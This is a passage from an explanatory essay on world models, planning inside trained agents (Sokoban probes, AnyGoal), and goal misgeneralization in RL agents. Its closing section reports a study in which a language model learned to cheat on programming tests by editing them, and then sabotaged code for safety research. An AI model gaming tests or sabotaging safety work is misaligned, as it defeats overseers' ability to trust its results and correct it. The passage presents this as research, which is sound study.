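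Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal by its own model, the procedure recovers that model, mistakes included. If a robot is wrong about gravity, its mistaken belief is more useful than the truth for predicting its next throw. But the observer then has to assume that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

### A recoverable model need not be a simulator

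A giant table could control the robot by listing the right button for every bet and the right move in every situation that follows. The procedure would recover the hit rate from this robot as easily as from any other, even though the robot never advances a representation of the scene step by step. Another robot might store the number 0.5 and compare k with half the number of throws. A third might imagine the 25 throws many times over and count the hits. All three press the same buttons, but only the third simulates. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, likewise notes that the theorem on causal models doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

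The theorem does restrict heuristics, though. A robot that always presses the right button almost never succeeds when k is 24. The rule "press left if k is more than half the throws" works from the original spot but can fail if the robot moves closer and hits the bucket 90 percent of the time. When k is 15, for example, the rule picks the left button, which succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, while the right button almost always succeeds. To do well from every spot, the robot needs a different threshold for each one, and these thresholds are the transition probabilities in another form. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities.

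A few narrow rules therefore aren't enough, but a large enough collection of them can be, much as the Othello network computes its board from many local rules. Because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, there is good reason to expect a capable agent of limited size to compute its answers somehow rather than store one for every goal. That argument isn't part of the theorem, which places no limit on the agent's memory and uses only a tiny fraction of the goals.

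A list of transition probabilities also leaves out things that a detailed simulator could represent. Suppose soft and hard throws each hit the bucket half the time, and a soft throw has just missed because of a gust of wind. A hard throw would have hit if the gust spoils soft throws and helps hard ones, but not if it spoils both. The hit rates are 0.5 in either case, so the robot would have to represent the wind to know whether a hard throw would have hit. Nayebi proves more generally that even perfect transition probabilities, which do predict the effects of actions, don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

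### Two models that fit the same records

The transition probabilities describe one environment, but an observer may want to know what an agent will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far the agent's past behavior helps, under assumptions that favor the observer. The agent has a world model that correctly predicts the effects of every action in its training environment, it always takes the action that is best according to that model, and the observer knows its objective. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

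In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, and the outcome is good or bad. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The table follows from the example's equations and gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcomes in training | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
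|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

During training, an AI with either model prescribes treatment 1. Then the hospital starts treating patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. An AI with model A keeps prescribing treatment 1, while an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. No amount of training data could have shown which model the AI has, because patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never had blood pressure at level 1 during training.

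The table also shows how much the observer can infer. Among the types whose blood pressure is normally at level 1, treatment 1 does better for type 1 and equally well for type 4, an advantage worth 20 percent of all patients. The other 60 percent could go entirely either way. After the change, the AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. With Y for the outcome, Z for blood pressure and a subscript for the treatment, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

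P₁(Y = 1, Z = 1) − P₀(Y = 1, Z = 1) > 1 − P(Z = 1)

The left side is the advantage seen in training (here 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2), and the right side is the share of patients never seen in the new condition (here 0.6). Prediction works best, and is least needed, when the "new" condition was already common in training.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. The observer then can't rule out any choice, whatever the AI did before. Observing the AI in more environments helps, as do assumptions about which variables influence which. Prediction is harder if the observer is also uncertain about the AI's objective. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with the official one in at least 90 percent of the cases that are officially healthy. Treatment 1 could then look up to 64 points worse to the AI, instead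 of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the AI's past behavior can't be used to predict its choice.

Knowing that the AI simulates wouldn't solve the problem, because both models could be simulators. The simulators with fixed and adjustable gravity likewise made the same predictions for every throw on Earth. Adapting the bets on repeated throws to this hospital wouldn't help either. They would reveal how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment, but these frequencies are the same in both models. The models differ in how blood pressure affects the outcome. Richens and colleagues note that this is why adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

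### Robustness and causal models

If an agent does well in many changed environments, its choices there can also reveal the causes. Suppose the hospital gives the second drug to a randomly chosen share q of patients, and the AI knows q but not who takes the drug. An AI with model A prescribes treatment 1 whatever q is. An AI with model B expects good outcomes in 0.4 + 0.4q of patients under treatment 0 and 0.6 − 0.2q under treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0 once q passes one third. If model A is correct, the AI with model B achieves good outcomes in only 20 percent of patients when everyone takes the drug, although 80 percent was possible, so an AI that does well at every q can't have model B.

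Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this argument. They consider changes that set a variable to some value or shift it, regardless of the other variables, as well as random mixtures of such changes. If an agent chooses optimally under all of them, one can work out from its choices which variables influence its objective, how they influence one another and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered causal model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to identify good decisions after any such change.

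The theorem applies to almost all environments. The exceptions depend on coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the results vary but never their average, so that it never changes the best choice. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision can't alter the variables that determine how good the result is. This holds for diagnosis, but not for a robot that moves objects and then has to deal with their new positions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to sequences of decisions.

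The robustness requirement is also extreme, because it covers changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have partial causal knowledge. This seems reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Recovering the model is a further problem, because the procedure in the proof assumes unlimited, exact answers about what the agent would do. *Math for AI safety* lists recovering world models from behavior as an open problem.

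In the ball-and-table example, the argument implies that a robot that throws accurately at any height and in any gravity, given those values, must contain information about how height and gravity affect where the ball lands. This excludes the rule "half the speed" but not the formula v√(2h/g).

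## How trained agents carry plans and goals into new environments

The theorem about general agents covers agents that can pursue many goals, so we can't use it to determine whether an agent trained on a single game plans its moves. To find out, researchers have to look inside the agent. They have done this in most detail for agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

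### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a "model-free" agent, which learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. Each of the three layers in its network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it and the side from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, yet it performed far better than a probe given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and often showed a complete solution early in the level.

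To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

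| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Box goes the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size often worked too, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent. The gap between the random and targeted edits is still large, especially in the third layer, which shows that the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode.

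Extra time improves the plan. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more updates, the decoded plan matched its later moves better. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of the same design and found that six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

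The agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. Waiting would not help an agent that simply mapped each board to a move.

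### How the network extends a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that one can read the network's plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of channels, each with one number per square. In 20 of them, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction.

The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets. At each update, its weights copy a mark to the neighboring square, so routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger mark suppresses the weaker one. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels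 lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

This account helps settle a disagreement about whether the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues had seen it plan a route down a corridor and then replace it with a longer one, apparently because the box would block the way. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans, because they found no number that represented a plan's value. It now seems that the network does compare routes, but square by square, through the strength of the marks.

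The agent therefore plans, in the sense that it chooses pushes by their predicted effects, but it doesn't simulate the game one board at a time. A route growing forward from a box passes through the box's future positions in order. But other routes grow backward from the targets at the same time, and no intermediate pattern represents the whole board at a single later moment. An agent can thus plan without simulating, although people usually describe planning as trying out actions in a simulator.

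Each of the network's rules extends a mark by only one square. But the same weights apply everywhere on the board, so together the rules form a general procedure for finding routes rather than a list of memorized cases.

### Larger and altered levels

A procedure that works the same way on every square should also work on bigger boards. The agent's original output layer accepted only ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls, so the 2024 study used a simpler replacement that works at any size. The agent then solved 221 of 486 levels (45 percent) that were no larger than the training boards, 38 of 203 (19 percent) that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 (13 percent) that were larger in both. Some of the levels it solved had more boxes than the four it had trained with.

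These percentages don't isolate the effect of size, because the levels came from existing collections and the larger ones may be harder in other ways. The new output layer was also only about 78 percent accurate on ordinary levels of medium difficulty.

Long zigzag corridors are a cleaner test, because they are easy apart from their length. The agent solved them up to a size of 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16, however long it had to think. The later study found that the marks fade as a route grows. If each extension kept 90 percent of a mark's strength, for example, 35 percent would be left after 10 squares and 1.5 percent after 40. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, and a different maze-like level up to 40 by 40. (The main text of the study gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the network stuck in a loop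 at that value.)

The agent's rule for extending a route was correct at any distance, and only the strength of the signal was tuned to small boards. Judged by its behavior alone, however, the agent would appear to use a heuristic that works only within a limited range. Failure on unfamiliar levels is therefore weak evidence about what kind of procedure an agent uses.

Bush and colleagues also altered levels by adding boxes and targets, making walls appear or vanish partway through, and removing the agent from the board. In their examples, the network still formed sensible plans. They chose these examples to illustrate the planning process, so the examples don't show how often it succeeds.

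### New goals for an old world model

The Sokoban agent learned to plan without an explicit world model. Other systems use one to plan, and they should be able to take on a new goal without retraining, as long as the model's predictions are accurate.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (*AnyGoal*, October 2026) trained several kinds of world model on recordings of experts doing four tasks, then gave the models new goals in the same environments. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a fixed position. In Avoid-T, it has to reach a corner without touching the block, and in Stack-T, it has to push the block partly over the target shape and turn it the opposite way. The researchers checked that each position and action in the new tasks also occurred in the training data, though the combinations were rare.

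Every model used the same planner. It sampled 300 sequences of actions, had the model predict where each would lead, kept the 30 that ended closest to the goal, and sampled new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds it carried out the average of the best ones.

| World model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
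| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% |
| IRASim | 5.3% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Best model given the true positions | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% |

Avoid-T requires only moving around on a flat surface, yet four of the five image-based models did much worse on it or failed completely. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on experts can learn to ignore the action. Suppose an expert at the low table always throws at 4 m/s when the bucket is 2 m away, and at 6 m/s when it is 3 m away. A model can then predict every landing place from the bucket's position alone. Given a throw at 6 m/s with the bucket at 2 m, it would still predict that the ball lands in the bucket. A planner using this model would find no speed that misses the bucket.

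To check whether the model was insensitive to actions, the researchers kept the situation fixed, changed the action, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction tended to change less in situations where experts nearly always did the same thing, such as when the agent in Push-T was still far from the block. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that insensitivity caused the failures in Avoid-T.

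The prediction errors suggest that at least some of the failures have a different cause. From Push-T to Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's short-range prediction error rose by 42 percent and its success rate fell sharply. The Sensorimotor World Model's error rose by 59 percent, but its success rate held steady. DriftWorld's error fell by 29 percent, while its success rate dropped to zero.

The problem may be how the planner measures distance to the goal. It compares the predicted outcome with the goal in the model's own representation, which may barely reflect the agent's position. DriftWorld, for instance, compares pixels, and two pictures of a small dot in different places differ by about the same amount whether the dots are close or far apart. The Sensorimotor World Model was also trained to work out which action connects two successive observations, which encourages it to keep track of whatever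 the agent controls.

The models that received the true positions did almost perfectly on Avoid-T, so rare combinations didn't harm their predictions much there. Tasks with a lot of contact are better evidence that a world model fails where it has little training data. In Stack-T, the short-range error of the best of these models was 476 times its very small error in Push-T. In another pair of tasks, the same model's success rate fell from 74 percent for inserting a peg into a slot to 17 percent for pulling one out. Part of each decline in performance could come from the new task being harder, because the researchers didn't train any models on the new tasks for comparison.

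### A coin at the end of the level

In AnyGoal, the researchers supplied the goal, so a failure could only come from the predictions or from how the planner used them. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn its goal from its rewards, and it can learn the wrong one. Two papers from 2022 established goal misgeneralization as a research topic.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agents earned their reward by touching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally. Putting the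 coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes further cases. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward.

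Both agents could fail this way without planning. "Keep going right" and "follow the partner" are heuristics, and the agents' skill at jumping or moving around carried over to the new situation. An agent with a planner could have learned the same wrong goals.

### Choosing between two objects

Each of these demonstrations compares two possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained many agents with different histories and gave them all the same choices to find out more generally which goals agents learn.

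The researchers' agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes toward an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors and four shapes give 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then retrained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black objects, for a total of 12 + 96 = 108 agents. For a second analysis, they added 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. Some of the added agents' mazes had also contained an object that earned no reward.

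Each test maze contained two objects. Extra colors and shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent ran 100 mazes per pair. Training had not covered what to do with two unfamiliar objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

They mostly didn't. Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent, as in chess ratings, where

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

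If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 64 percent of the time, and A over C 76 percent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Excluding near ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted with 89.73 percent accuracy which object it would choose more often in the remaining pairs.

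Shape usually mattered more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Black mattered least, perhaps because the walls were also black. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the agents' image-recognition network, since earlier studies found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. Another kind of network might weigh the features differently.

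Agents also kept early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less from the second stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on a red cross.

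### Predicting preferences from training

Those scores come from observing each agent's choices. Brown and Young also wanted to predict those choices from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each color and shape, and simulates how training changes them.

The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and the chance p that the agent reaches it when nothing else is there is

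p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The imitation training then adjusts the ten numbers step by step to increase

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) is the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Without the second term, v would keep growing forever. With it, v settles at 1/τ. The fitted τ was about 0.70, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81 percent chance of reaching the goal.

Each feature also has a learning strength, which determines how much of the increase it receives. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The table shows the results of a simplified version that starts every value at zero, ignores the influence of one feature on another, and counts a fully learned goal as 1.

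| Training goals, in order | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

In the third row, the values for blue and diamonds persist because the agent never sees a blue diamond in the second stage, so it never loses reward by pursuing one. In the last row, the red cross is already worth 0.56 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.44 remains to be learned, so crosses gain 0.29 instead of 0.66. In this simplified version, the agent ends up valuing red diamonds (1.15) slightly more than red crosses (1.00), its most recent goal.

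The full method uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the difference between the predicted and observed probabilities.

| Prediction | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Last training goal only | 0.204 |
| All training goals, order ignored | 0.153 |
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

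The method closes about 79 percent of the gap between guessing and the best that any set of scores can do. Its error was almost the same, at 0.153, for agents left out of the fitting. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the method had an error of 0.185 on agents trained in two stages, about half that of guessing. The earlier stage clearly matters, but ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference on average. The order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

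The method predicted the favored object correctly 87.7 percent of the time, close to the 89.73 percent from each agent's own choices. Another version of the measure, which excludes the mazes where an agent reached neither object, gives 79.0 percent and may be the fairer comparison.

Brown and Young used only one kind of network and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training, and trained each agent once. Some differences between individual agents may therefore be due to chance, but the averages over many agents should be more reliable.

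### Do coherent preferences need a planner?

An agent that compares outcomes and picks the best one would choose consistently, but so would a much simpler agent. Suppose each color and shape attracts the agent with a fixed strength, and the agent usually heads for the object whose features add up to the stronger attraction. Its choices would fit a set of scores, because every object has a single total.

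Brown and Young's results fit this description fairly well. They gave each agent one value per feature and added these values up. The error was 0.125, so the sums account for about 88 percent of what any set of scores can explain. Coherent preferences therefore show that an agent evaluates objects on a common scale, but they don't show that it predicts the consequences of its moves.

The mazes probably didn't require much planning either. On average only a fifth of the squares were walls, so an agent that headed toward an object and sidestepped obstacles would often get there. A better test would put the preferred object behind a long wall, like the bucket behind the fence, and vary the length of the detour. An agent that plans and has learned that extra steps reduce its reward should switch to the nearer object when the detour gets too long, while an agent that is simply drawn to the preferred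 object might get stuck at the wall.

### Mechanism and goal in one agent

Taufeeque and colleagues' study of the Sokoban network examined both how the agent plans and what it values. The agent usually takes short routes because they tend to connect a box to a target first. The strength of a route's marks doesn't depend on its length, even though training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step.

The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route because its marks were stronger when they arrived. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two left, the network chose the shorter one.

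The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal by reasoning internally, and say that what it values differs harmlessly from its training reward. One could equally say that it has the right goal and a planner that uses the first complete route it finds. The network still pushes the boxes onto the targets, and the difference appeared only with an artificial memory. A more natural test would be a level with a long straight route and a shorter winding one, because the network extends routes more strongly in a straight line than around corners.

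In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the goals of an agent from the work of Langosco and colleagues. The agent had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in its network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the agent by editing them. They identified part of what drives the agent but did not determine whether it plans its route.

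Neither study shows an agent using a decoded plan to pursue a misgeneralized goal. This combination would matter most for safety, as with the robot that skillfully hits the wrong bucket. Researchers could look for it by training a Sokoban agent on levels where, say, the targets are always next to a wall of a certain color, then moving that color to a different wall and checking where the decoded routes end.

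### Proxy goals in language-model agents

Language models go through more stages of training than the maze agents, from predicting text to earning rewards for solving tasks. At each stage they can learn a proxy goal, one that usually earned reward in training but isn't what the developers wanted. Passing a program's tests is an example, because a program that passes its tests is usually correct.

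In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. As it did, it began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating but showed much less of the other bad behavior. Two models can therefore cheat equally often in training and behave very differently elsewhere.

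How often a model cheats can help developers decide how closely to supervise it, but it doesn't show why the model cheats. A model might cheat because it plans to get the highest score, because it has a habit of changing any test that fails, or because it misunderstood what was allowed. A low rate is just as ambiguous, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat.

Changing the task could help distinguish between these explanations. If editing the test no longer raised the score, and the model could detect this, a model that planned for a high score should stop or find another way to cheat, while one with a fixed habit would keep editing the test. Clear instructions forbidding the edit should stop a model that had only misunderstood the task. A single result wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model can also learn a separate habit for each situation.
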